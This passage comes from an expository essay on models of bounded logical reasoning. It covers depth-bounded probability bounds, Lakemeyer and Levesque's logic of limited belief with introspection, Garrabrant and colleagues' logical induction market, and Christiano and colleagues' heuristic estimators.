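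A reasoner that splits on each of n simple claims reaches full assignments of true and false by level n. The two bounds then meet for every claim and obey the laws of probability exactly. Baldi and Hosni prove that any probability function can be reached in this way. Conversely, the bounds converge to a probability if the splits eventually settle every claim and expose every contradiction. But splitting everywhere on n claims produces 2^n cases, as many as there are columns in Nilsson's table, so convergence does not reduce the computation needed for an exact answer.

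Some compound claims need far fewer cases. Baldi and colleagues work through "A or B" for a reasoner that starts with no information. At level 0 its lower bound is 0. At level 1 it can split on A, to which it gives 0.5, or on B, to which it gives 0.4, and that value becomes its lower bound. At level 2 its lower bound is 0.7 whichever claim it splits on first. If it starts with A, it adds 0.2 for "B but not A", and if it starts with B, it adds 0.3 for "A but not B". It needs the second split only where the first claim is false, because otherwise "A or B" is already true.

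The same pattern covers n claims joined by "or" with n levels but only n + 1 final cases. The mathematician with ten doubtful lemmas could use it to estimate the chance that at least one is false, with eleven cases instead of 1,024. But she would have to supply a weight for "the first lemma is false", then for "the first is true but the second is false", and so on. These weights depend on how the lemmas are connected, which she did not know. The method is still useful because it sets out which judgements she has to make and in what order.

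### Restrictions that keep the bounds computable

For the 2022 version, Baldi and Hosni consider a relative of probabilistic satisfiability. Given a list of constraints on the credences in some claims, is there a set of level-k bounds that fits them? They prove that a computer can answer in polynomial time under these restrictions:

- k is fixed in advance.
- The reasoner starts with weights on the claims that appear in the constraints.
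- It makes the same splits under every starting claim.
- It splits only on parts of the starting claims, and chooses splits that settle as many of those parts as possible.

The algorithm tries every permitted pattern of splits and solves a set of linear inequalities for each. If the starting claims have s parts in all, there are at most s^(2^k − 1) patterns. Making the same splits everywhere keeps the number of patterns from growing exponentially with the number of starting claims.

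The incoherent credences from the earlier example, 0.6 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.2 in "A and B", pass the test at level 0 but fail at level 1. At level 0, weights of 0.4 on A, 0.5 on B and 0.1 on "A and B" give lower bounds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. All three upper bounds are 1, because no starting claim refutes another at this level, so each credence lies within its bounds. At level 1 the reasoner splits on "A and B", and every resulting case settles all three claims. The upper and lower bounds are now equal, so the weights would again have to add up to 1.1, and the credences fail. A reasoner could therefore use low levels to filter for incoherence with little computation, but a pass at level k guarantees little about level k + 1.

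Without restrictions, bounded reasoning can be harder to compute than ideal reasoning, as Baldi and Hosni warned in 2020. A model that is more realistic about what people can infer may therefore still be too demanding for people to use. A probability function on n simple claims needs 2^n − 1 numbers, but a Dempster–Shafer belief function needs 2^(2^n) − 1, which for three claims means 255 numbers instead of 7. A level-k reasoner may need even more, because it can give different weights to equivalent sentences that it has not yet recognised as equivalent.

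### Worlds where a claim is both true and false

None of these measures covers a reasoner's beliefs about its own beliefs. Lakemeyer and Levesque's *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (2026) extends one of their earlier logics to cover them. Their reasoner starts from a *knowledge base*, a finite list of all the sentences it believes at the outset.

In each of its possible worlds, a simple claim is false (0), true (1) or both (\*). A world supports a simple claim if the claim's value is 1 or \*, and supports its negation if the value is 0 or \*. It supports "A or B" if it supports at least one of them. The reasoner's state is the set of all worlds that support its whole knowledge base, and the reasoner believes at level 0 whatever every world in that set supports.

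The test case has two simple claims, p and q, which give nine possible worlds. Seven of them support both "p or q" and "not p or q". Six of these also support q. In the seventh, q is false and p has the value \*, so p's truth supports the first sentence and p's falsity supports the second. Because of this world, the reasoner does not believe q at level 0.

To move up a level, the reasoner removes worlds of this kind. A world excludes p if p has the value 0, and it excludes "not p" if p has the value 1. To test a world, the reasoner looks at all the worlds in its set that exclude at least as much as that one does. If some simple claim has the value \* in all of them, the reasoner removes the tested world, because it could not exclude what that world excludes without treating the claim as both true and false. In the test case, only the seventh world excludes q, and p has the value \* there,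 so the reasoner removes it. All six remaining worlds support q, so the reasoner believes q at level 1.

This procedure matches *resolution*, a standard method of automated proof. Resolution derives "A or B" from two sentences of the form "p or A" and "not p or B". For example, it derives "q or q", which is just q, from "p or q" and "not p or q". One *round* of resolution applies this rule to every suitable pair of sentences at once. Lakemeyer and Levesque proved in 2020 that k rounds of removal leave exactly the worlds that support everything derivable from the knowledge base in k rounds of resolution.

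Beliefs at level k therefore carry over to level k + 1. Everything the reasoner believes follows from its knowledge base, because the rule never removes an ordinary world, where each claim is either true or false, but not both. Every claim that follows from the knowledge base becomes a belief at some level. The model's worlds are complete, unlike the states of depth-bounded logic, but Bjerring's theorem does not apply to them because some contain blatant inconsistencies, and each round removes only some of these inconsistent worlds.

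### What a reasoner believes about its other levels

When a reasoner working at level k considers the claim "I believe A at level j", which rule applies depends on whether j or k is larger.

If j is at most k, the reasoner has already done j rounds of removal. It checks whether every world left after round j supports A. If so, it believes that it believes A at level j, and otherwise it believes that it does not. In the test case, a reasoner at level 1 believes q, believes that it believes q at level 1, and believes that it does not believe q at level 0. A reasoner at level 0 correctly believes that it does not believe q at level 0. Introspection is therefore complete at the reasoner's own level and below.

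If j is greater than k, the reasoner has not done the extra rounds. It knows only that the worlds left after round j will be a subset of those left after round k, so it has to allow for every subset. It counts "I believe A at level j" as supported only if every world in every subset supports A. The whole set is one of these subsets, so the reasoner must already believe A at level k. It counts the negation as supported only if every subset contains a world that fails to support A, which never happens because the empty subset contains no worlds.

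A reasoner that does not believe A at level k therefore has no view at k on whether it will believe A at k + 1. The next round may remove all the worlds where A is not true, or it may leave one, and the reasoner can find out only by doing the round. With both sentences about g, one round is enough to establish q. With "p or q" alone, no number of rounds is enough, because q is false in an ordinary world that the rule never removes. In both cases, the reasoner has no view at level 0 on whether it will believe q at level 1. In a logic that Lakemeyer and Levesque published in 2013, the reasoner knew at level 0 whether it would believe a claim at level 8. They now think this is much too strong, and they seem right, since such a reasoner would have the results of eight rounds of work without doing any.

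The new rule may err in the other direction. At level 0, the reasoner does not believe "either I will believe q at level 1 or I will not". Lakemeyer and Levesque acknowledge that this is surprising and explain that the reasoner treats claims about higher levels as if they were unrelated. But it accepts "p or not p" at level 0 for any ordinary claim p. Someone who hasn't yet done a long sum would agree that she will either finish it or not.

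The reasoner also never rules out that it will one day believe a contradiction. That is too cautious if its knowledge base is guaranteed to be consistent, so Lakemeyer and Levesque try a variant in which every set of worlds must contain at least one ordinary world. A reasoner that believes A then also believes that it will never believe "not A". But the variant makes reasoning at level 0 intractable. In the test case, q is true in every ordinary world that supports the knowledge base, and every permitted subset contains such a world. The reasoner therefore believes at level 0 that it will not believe "not q" at level 1, although it doesn't yet believe q. They prove that it has a belief of this form about exactly those claims that follow from its knowledge base. Assuming consistency thus restores a kind of omniscience through beliefs about beliefs. Anyone who could compute all the reasoner's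 level-0 beliefs could determine every logical consequence of its knowledge base, which is as hard as deciding propositional satisfiability.

### When nested beliefs are tractable

For the original version, Lakemeyer and Levesque prove that, under several assumptions, a computer can determine in time polynomial in the size of the knowledge base whether a reasoner with that knowledge base believes a given claim at level k. This holds even if the claim contains beliefs about beliefs.

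- k is fixed.
- The claim in question and each sentence in the knowledge base are small, however many sentences there are.
- The language is propositional, so it has no "for every" or "there is".
- The knowledge base describes only the world and does not mention the reasoner's beliefs.

The algorithm works from the inside out. It takes an innermost statement of the form "I believe A at level j", where A mentions no beliefs, and replaces it with "true" or "false" if the reasoner can settle it at level k. If the reasoner has no view, the algorithm replaces the statement with a new simple claim about which nothing is known. It repeats this until no statements about belief are left, then checks the resulting ordinary claim.

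For example, suppose the knowledge base contains p and "if p then q", and we want to know whether the reasoner believes at level 0 that "p is true, I believe p at level 1, and I do not believe q at level 0". The reasoner already believes p at level 0, so "I believe p at level 1" becomes "true". It needs one round of resolution to derive q, so "I believe q at level 0" becomes "false". This leaves "p and true and not false", which the reasoner believes at level 0.

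Each statement about belief requires one check, so a claim with ten layers of belief needs about ten times as many checks as a claim with one. Deeper nesting therefore adds little computation in this logic.

Depth in compound claims is harder to handle because the algorithm first rewrites each sentence as a list of "or" sentences joined by "and", which can make it exponentially longer. For example, a claim that joins twenty pairs by "or", each of the form "A and B", becomes 2^20 sentences, more than a million. The assumption that sentences are small hides this growth. It is reasonable for a large database of short facts, but much less so for the deeply nested compounds that made coherence hard to check. A claim such as "for every n below 1,000 there is an m such that f(n) = f(m)" would also have to be written out case by case. The 2020 logic has quantifiers, but Lakemeyer and Levesque have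 not yet worked out how to combine them with nested beliefs or whether the combination would be tractable.

### Steps that different logics count differently

The test case needs level 1 in both logics, but a level means something different in each. Only making a supposition raises the level in depth-bounded logic, while rounds of resolution raise it in Lakemeyer and Levesque's logic. The table gives the lowest level at which each conclusion can be derived.

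| Inference | Depth-bounded logic | Lakemeyer and Levesque |
|---|---|---|
| "p or not p", from no information | 1 | 0 |
| "q or p", from "p or q" | 1 | 0 |
| q, from p and "if p then q" | 0 | 1 |
| q, from "p or q" and "not p or q" | 1 | 1 |
| q, from the four sentences with p, r and q | 2 | 2 |
| the end of a chain of 1,000 conditionals, from its start | 0 | 10 |

In the last row, the reasoner knows the first claim and 1,000 sentences of the form "if this claim, then the next". Depth-bounded logic derives the final claim at depth zero, because the derivation needs no suppositions. Each round of resolution joins neighbouring sentences along the whole chain at once and can double the length of the joined stretches, so ten rounds are enough for this chain.

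"Level 10" therefore has no fixed meaning outside a particular logic, and neither scale measures running time. A computer at level 0 of depth-bounded logic still has to apply a rule 1,000 times to reach the end of the chain. The levels only set a limit that makes it possible to prove that the total work stays polynomial.

Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, count every application of a rule as a step and distinguish what a reasoner believes now from what she could come to believe within n steps. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, may not yet believe that the streets are wet, but she can answer at once if asked. In this model, logical competence means having that ability. It does not require her to believe every easy consequence of her beliefs in advance, because that requirement would make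 her logically omniscient.

If the reasoner can reach p in one step and "if p then q" in two, it can reach q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps, where the last step combines the two premises. The end of the 1,000-link chain is 1,000 steps away if the rules allow only one link at a time. Bjerring and Skipper leave n and the list of rules open so that the same model can describe a trained logician and a beginner.

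The drawback of this flexibility is that the model ignores the work of finding a proof. A conclusion counts as within reach if some sequence of n steps leads to it, however long that sequence takes to find. If ten inferences were available at each point, there would be 10^20 possible sequences of twenty steps, and a reasoner might search for centuries before it found a twenty-step proof. Lakemeyer and Levesque's levels reflect the work of search better, because a round of resolution draws every available conclusion and not just the useful ones. The difference hardly matters for a single familiar inference, such as the one about the wet streets, but search is most of the work when nobody has found the proof yet.

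### The price of another level

The tractability theorems give polynomial bounds only for a fixed level k, and the work can grow very quickly as k rises. In Baldi and Hosni's algorithm, starting claims with 100 parts allow up to 100 patterns of splits at level 1, a million at level 2, 10^14 at level 3 and 10^30 at level 4. Baldi and Hosni describe the algorithm as essentially brute force and expect better ones. The earlier version by Baldi and colleagues restricts the splits further by requiring the reasoner to use the same simple claim for every unsettled case at a given level, so it cannot choose its next claim based on what it has just supposed. With 100 simple claims, it has at most 161,700 sets of splits to consider at level 3.

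Resolution has a similar problem. A round can produce roughly one new sentence for every pair of old ones, so in the worst case a knowledge base of 1,000 sentences could grow to around a million after one round, 10^12 after two and 10^24 after three. Many knowledge bases will grow far more slowly, since most pairs of sentences can't be resolved with each other. But in both methods the exponent in the worst-case bound roughly doubles with each level, so in hard cases a practical reasoner may have to stop at level 2 or 3.

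No fixed level is enough to reach every conclusion. In Lakemeyer and Levesque's logic, k rounds can combine at most 2^k sentences of the knowledge base into one conclusion, so a reasoner restricted to three rounds will miss any conclusion that depends on nine or more of them. Raising k always helps with some claims, but neither logic provides a way to choose k.

A more serious limitation of the 2026 logic is that its beliefs have no probabilities. If f is too slow to run, the reasoner believes neither "f(7) = 3" nor "f(7) is not 3", whereas a sensible person would give each digit a credence of about 1/10. The reasoner also can't assign probabilities to its own future beliefs, so it can't express "another round would probably settle this", which is the kind of judgement it needs when deciding whether to do another round. The depth-bounded measures do supply numbers, but their language can't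 express claims about the reasoner's own bounds.

One could try to combine the two by weighting the possible outcomes of the next round, whereas Lakemeyer and Levesque's reasoner allows for every subset of worlds and favours none. An obvious basis for the weights would be how often earlier rounds had settled similar claims, but these logics include no record of this.

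## Pricing sentences over time with logical induction

*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, lets a reasoner use a record of how earlier, similar claims turned out. It puts no cap on inference steps. The reasoner gives probabilities to sentences long before anyone proves or refutes them. The main requirement is that nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money by betting against those probabilities.

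### A market in sentences

On each day n, the reasoner has a list of sentences with a probability for each, and the next day it revises and extends the list. Garrabrant and colleagues make the list explicit to separate what a reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but they have to count the ones in a much longer sum to know whether it is even.

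A *deductive process* slowly produces theorems. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D1, D2, D3 and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dn contains every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The process is like a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a public database. The reasoner can read the database, but it is meant to estimate how likely sentences are to be true before their proofs appear there.

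The reasoner's probabilities serve as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.4 means that anyone may buy or sell a share for 40 cents. A *trader* is a sequence of daily sets of orders, which may depend on the prices so far. It is *efficient* if a program can write out the orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

Some sentences take a very long time to prove or disprove, and some are never settled, so the framework needs a way to value shares that have not paid out. On day n, a *plausible world* is any assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dn true. A trader's holdings may have different values in different plausible worlds. The trader *exploits* the prices if its possible net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded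 below but not above. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. Until then the trader may be down by as much as $4.50, because the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds. From day 10 it is true in every plausible world, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

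A trader can also exploit prices on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once "A or B" appears in the database, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stay where they are, the trader can repeat the purchase forever. The criterion rules out this kind of exploitation, so it constrains the prices of related sentences relative to one another as well as individually.

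Logical induction weakens the old betting argument for coherence. That argument demands omniscience, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can construct a sure loss for the reasoner. Logical induction considers only efficient bookmakers and allows the reasoner to lose any finite amount.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this criterion, even though there are infinitely many efficient traders and each reacts to the prices. Their construction starts with the simplest case, a single trader whose orders the reasoner can anticipate.

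Suppose that at a price of p the trader buys 0.6 − p shares of some sentence, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.6 it does nothing. A second trader, given half weight, buys half of 0.3 − p shares. Together they buy 0.75 − 1.5p shares, which is zero when p is 0.5. At that price the first trader buys a tenth of a share and the second sells a tenth, so their orders cancel and leave the reasoner with no bet that it could lose.

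With many sentences, a trader's order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Suppose a rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the present prices, lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and keeps it between 0 and 1. If the orders vary continuously with the prices, then by Brouwer's fixed point theorem this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world. Without continuity, such prices may not exist. For example, if a trader buys a share below 60 cents and sells one at 60 cents or above, the rule changes the price wherever it is set. The framework therefore admits only traders whose orders vary continuously with the prices.

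A computer may not be able to write down the exact fixed point, so the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n in any world. These gains total less than $1 over all days.

The next step is to replace the single trader with a combination of all the efficient traders. A program can list these traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit and stopping each program when its time runs out.

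1. On day n, only the first n traders on the list take part.
2. A budget rule scales down a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. Since nobody knows how much a good strategy has to risk, the combination includes a copy of each trader for every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
3. The copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the whole combination can never lose more than $2.

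Each day the algorithm sets prices at which this combined trader gains almost nothing. Suppose some efficient trader exploited these prices. One of its budgeted copies would then gain without limit, and the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of those gains while losing at most $2 on everything else. The combined trader would therefore also gain without limit, which is impossible because the prices keep its total gain below $1. So no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

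The argument does not depend on what the sentences are about or how deeply they are nested. Any sentence the reasoner can write down may have a price, including sentences about the reasoner's own prices.

### Compound claims

The price of the sentence "f(7) is even and f(8) is even" is listed separately from the prices of its two halves. The definition of a logical inductor contains no rule for calculating one from the others. The prices are connected because an efficient trader could profit from a lasting mismatch.

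Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of seven linked claims of which exactly three are true, though it is hard to tell which three. The example can be extended to an endless series of such groups, one for each day. If the seven prices in a group add up to $3.20, a trader can sell one share of each claim and will eventually owe exactly $3. If they add up to $2.80, it can buy one share of each and gain 20 cents. Since no trader gains without limit, the sum for the nth group on day n has to approach $3 as n grows.

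The individual prices may keep changing. If nothing distinguishes the seven claims, each should be priced at about 3/7, or 0.43. If the reasoner then refutes one of them, the other six have to average 0.5, and if it proves one of those, the remaining five have to average 0.4. Other evidence will push particular prices up or down, but the sum stays near 3.

The general theorem, *affine coherence*, covers any linear relation of this kind. Suppose a program can efficiently write out a sequence of weighted sums of sentences, with a fixed limit on the total size of the weights in each sum. If the nth sum lies between a and b in every world consistent with the theory, then its value at day-n prices also lies between a and b, up to an error that goes to zero as n grows. The prices come to satisfy these relations long before the reasoner knows which of the sentences are true.

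In an endless series of proofs like the mathematician's, each with ten lemmas, the price of "all ten lemmas are true" will eventually lie between 0.5 and 0.95, the limits set by her separate credences. Affine coherence doesn't determine where in this range the price should be, but the outcomes of earlier proofs can. If proofs of a recognisable kind hold up 80% of the time, a trader can profit by buying at 0.6, even if no one understands how the lemmas depend on one another.

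The fixed limit on the weights matters for very deep compounds. If the nth proof has n lemmas, the lower limit involves a sum of n prices, and the weights grow with n. Dividing the whole relation by n makes the theorem apply again, but it also divides the error, so the error in the original relation may still grow with n, though more slowly than n itself. The upper limit avoids this problem because it compares the whole proof with one lemma at a time.

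Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any list of axioms that a program can generate and that is consistent with the background theory, a logical inductor's limiting price for "the first n axioms are all true" never falls below some fixed positive number, however large n becomes. By contrast, if a reasoner gave each axiom of set theory an independent probability of 1/2, its credence in the first n together would be 2^−n, which falls towards 0 as n grows.

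The inductor stays permanently uncertain about some true "for every" claims, as Sawin and Demski's theorem requires. Its limiting price for any sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute is strictly between 0 and 1. For example, an inductor for arithmetic never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. But for any computable function h, however fast it grows, the inductor's price on day n for "no proof in arithmetic of at most h(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches 1 as n grows.

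### Learning about a chain without resolving its links

To see how the framework handles chained claims, we can replace the single claim "g(f(7)) = 1" with the family "g(f(n)) = 1" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose running both programs on the nth case takes until day 2^n, but writing down the nth claim takes only a few symbols.

The first result concerns patterns without exceptions. Whatever f(n) is, g returns 0 or 1, so each sentence "g(f(n)) is 0 or 1" is a theorem that can in principle be proved by running the programs. There may be no general proof that covers every n at once. The theorem of *provability induction* is that if a program can efficiently write out a sequence of theorems, the day-n price of the nth theorem approaches 1. If the price repeatedly fell below 0.9, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents and start again. So the reasoner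 comes to believe the nth sentence by day n, although its proof may not arrive until day 2^n.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy reading Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one without a proof, even if its proof would be far longer than any he had checked.

The claims may also get deeper from day to day. Let the nth sentence be "applying f to 7, then f to the result, and so on n times, gives a digit from 0 to 9". This chained claim has depth n, but a program can write it in a number of symbols proportional to n, and every sentence in the sequence is a theorem. Provability induction depends on how hard a claim is to write down, not on how hard it is to resolve, so it applies here just as it did at depth two.

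Most interesting chains have no such certain pattern. Suppose that g(f(n)) = 1 for 40% of all n, and that the cases look random. Garrabrant and colleagues call a family of claims *pseudorandom* with frequency 0.4, relative to the inductor, if 40% of the claims are true in the long run in every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make, even when the rule can use the market prices. The day-n price of "g(f(n)) = 1" then approaches 0.4, even if the reasoner has no good estimate of f(n).

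The running example makes this look easier than it is because f returns a digit. That gives g only ten possible inputs, and the database will eventually contain all ten of its values, leaving only f uncertain. If f instead returns larger and larger numbers, each case needs a new value of g, so both functions stay uncertain. The theorem applies to this version unchanged.

The reasoner can also learn finer patterns. Suppose g(f(n)) = 1 for 60% of multiples of 3 and 30% of other n. The overall frequency is still 40%, but a trader that bought on multiples of 3 and sold on the rest would exploit a constant price of 0.4. If nothing more is predictable, the prices approach 0.6 on multiples of 3 and 0.3 on the rest.

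Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the framework's authors, described a related result in the discussion below Yuan's article. Suppose two families of claims are each hard to decide, but their nth members are usually both true or both false. The prices of the paired claims will eventually track each other, except where the inductor can predict that the claims differ. Evidence about one chain can therefore inform the estimate for another. The mathematician Mike Shulman replied that few of the analogies mathematicians use can be lined up as two such sequences of matching statements. His objection seems fair for conjectures from different fields, but much less so for programs, because their inputs are already numbered.

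A reasoner's errors may not average out when many claims depend on the same unknown fact. Garrabrant and colleagues consider claims in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the claims in a block depend on the same very late digit of pi and are true if it is even. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should price each claim at about 0.5, and a logical inductor learns to do so. But a billion claims in a row may turn out true, and the reasoner will then look badly calibrated although it made no mistake. In general, the average difference between an inductor's prices and the truth comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, but it need not stay there. It does converge to zero on any selection of claims spaced widely enough for an efficient program to determine whether each one is true before the next must be priced.

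Such feedback can be extremely slow. If the nth chain takes until day 2^n to run, the reasoner has seen the results of nine chains by day 1,000 and nineteen by day 1,000,000. Nineteen results are too few to reliably distinguish a frequency of 40% from one of 50%. The theorem still holds because it sets no limit on how many days the reasoner can take.

### Suppositions and expected values

The textbook formula for a chain uses conditional probabilities, such as the probability that g(3) = 1 given that f(7) = 3. A logical inductor's equivalent is the conditional price of A given B, which is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 1. The cap is necessary because the inductor may not yet have learned that "A and B" can't be more probable than B. If on day 17 it priced "A and B" at 0.12 and B at 0.01, the uncapped result would be 12.

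Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning all of a logical inductor's prices on a sentence B gives a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom. For example, conditioning an inductor that starts with no mathematical axioms on the axioms of arithmetic gives an inductor for arithmetic.

This helps less with chains than it seems to. All but one of the suppositions about f(7) contradict arithmetic. Once such a contradiction appears in the database, no plausible world remains in which to value any trader's holdings. No trader can then exploit any prices, so every set of prices meets the criterion, and the theorem no longer constrains the conditional prices. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how well their inductors work for questions about impossible suppositions.

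A reasoner can avoid the problem by pricing joint claims. "g(f(n)) = 1" is true exactly when one of the ten sentences "f(n) = y and g(y) = 1" is true, and at most one of them can be true. Affine coherence makes the price of the chained claim approach the sum of the ten joint prices. When the reasoner rules out a value of y, the joint price for that value falls to 0, so the reasoner never has to say what would have followed from it.

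Many questions about programs ask for a quantity instead of a yes or no. For these, Garrabrant and colleagues define a *logically uncertain variable* as a description that the theory proves to pick out exactly one number, such as "f(7) divided by 10". For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is an average of n prices:

(price of "X > 0" + price of "X > 1/n" + … + price of "X > (n − 1)/n") ÷ n.

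Suppose X is f(7) divided by 10, and on day 10 the reasoner thinks all ten digits are equally likely. The ten prices are then 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0. Their average is 0.45, which corresponds to an expected digit of 4.5.

An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1, however inconsistent the prices are. Multiplying each possible value by its price and adding up the results can give a number outside that range. For example, a reasoner that hasn't yet noticed that f(7) has only one value might price both "f(7) = 8" and "f(7) = 9" at 0.9. With digits divided by 10, the sum would be at least 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.53, which corresponds to an expected digit of more than 15.

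Expected values add up as they do in ordinary probability theory. The expected average of f(n) and f(n + 1) approaches the average of their expected values, even if the outputs depend on each other in ways the reasoner doesn't understand. This makes sums and averages much easier to handle than conjunctions. But an expected value for f(7) is not enough to estimate g(f(7)). Suppose g returns 1 only for the digits 4 and 5. The expected value of f(7) is 4.5 both when 4 and 5 are equally likely and when 0 and 9 are, but g(f(7)) is certain to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The reasoner therefore has to learn about g(f(n)) directly, as it does with the chained sentence.

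### Guarantees without a deadline

Each learning theorem concerns an infinite family of claims and guarantees accurate prices only from some day N onwards, with no limit on how large N may be. For a single deep claim such as "g(f(7)) = 1", the theorems guarantee only that the price will eventually approach 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, which the reasoner could also achieve by running the programs until they finish.

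Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days in any way we like. For example, we could set every price on the 23rd day to 0, including the price of "1+1=2". Traders would profit from that day, but only by a finite amount, and the logical induction criterion forbids only unlimited gains. The same is true if we set bad prices on each of the first billion days. So we can't infer anything about a reasoner's price for "g(f(7)) = 1" tomorrow just from knowing that it is a logical inductor.

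A partial answer is that every claim belongs to many families. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a program that may or may not output 17 on input 32. This claim belongs to the family where the output is always 17 and the input varies, and to the family where the input is always 32 and the output varies, among others. If the reasoner has already learned the patterns in several of these families, its price for the single claim is probably sensible. This is a good reason for optimism about an inductor that has run for long enough, but it doesn't establish how long that is.

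The actual algorithm's early behavior gives little reason to expect it to do better than the criterion requires. On day n it uses only the first n traders from an arbitrarily ordered list, and any sentence that none of them trades has a price of 0. A deep claim and its negation may therefore both be priced at 0 for a long time. Traders later in the list also start with less weight, and the one in position 1,000 has a total starting weight of 2^−1000, or about 10^−301. Even if it doubled its money on every bet, it would need roughly a thousand wins before it had much influence on prices. If the nth win came from a chain that takes until day 2^n to run, the thousandth would arrive on day 2^1000.

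The time needed for each day's work is no better, because the algorithm finds prices by trying every possible list of fractions in turn and checking each list against every relevant assignment of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues chose these definitions for clarity, not speed, and they don't give a running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions. They expect a general trade-off between the time an inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days it needs to reach good ones. Changing which traders count as efficient moves an inductor along this trade-off. For example, an inductor that has to withstand only traders with a running time of order n² could run faster but would notice fewer patterns.

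Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose we had a program that, for any provable sentence and any margin of error, calculated a day after which the inductor's price stays within that margin of 1. We could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence S is provable by running two searches side by side.

1. The first search looks for a proof of S. If it finds one, S is provable.
2. The second search looks for a margin and a later day on which the price of S is further from 1 than the program allows for a provable sentence. If it finds one, S is not provable.

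One of the searches always succeeds, because if S has no proof, its limiting price is below 1 and the second search eventually finds a violation. The two searches would therefore decide whether S is provable. No program can do this for every sentence of a theory rich enough to describe computations, so no program can calculate such deadlines for all provable sentences.

This argument relies on sentences that may have no proof. It does not rule out useful deadlines for a narrower class, such as claims about programs known to finish within a certain time, which are the kind a bounded reasoner would care about most. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the relation between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem, and describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. The algorithm also cannot concentrate its effort on a claim that matters for a decision.

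Even a fast version of the algorithm would be hard to interpret. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the framework, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. The price of "g(f(7)) = 1" results from the combined orders of a great many traders, most of which have nothing to do with f or g, so if it rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in a day, there may be no short explanation. Someone who has found a promising but inconclusive argument about f(7) also has no way to enter it into the market and see how far it should move the price.

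## Carrying estimates through chains of computations

Mathematicians often have arguments that fall short of proof but still justify a good guess. A *heuristic estimator* would take such arguments as input, which a logical inductor cannot do directly. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines it as an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the quantity's value. Like a proof checker, which takes a claim and a purported proof, it evaluates arguments it is given, but it doesn't need a complete proof to give an answer. It returns a number even when it has no arguments, and each new argument can change that number.

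*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, which is to estimate the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is computed, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. The first proof was valid but moved the estimate further from 78. Even an ideal estimator would sometimes do this, because the parts not yet computed may change the estimate in the opposite direction.

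Most of the arguments Christiano and his co-authors study rely on the *presumption of independence*. If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates. For example, we estimated earlier that a number near N has a 1/ln N chance of being prime. For x near N, the presumption then puts the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime at about 1/(ln N)². Further arguments can reveal a dependence. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together, including this one, raise the estimated number of twin primes by about 30%.

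The presumption gives the same first estimate for x and x + 1 both being prime. Once someone points out that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, the estimate falls to a single pair, 2 and 3. A heuristic probability therefore covers only chance, such as an unusually empty stretch of numbers, and not the possibility that someone will find a dependence that overturns the calculation.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have.

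- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of its estimates.
- If one of its arguments proves that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate is at least 0.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- It multiplies the estimates of two quantities if no argument relates them.

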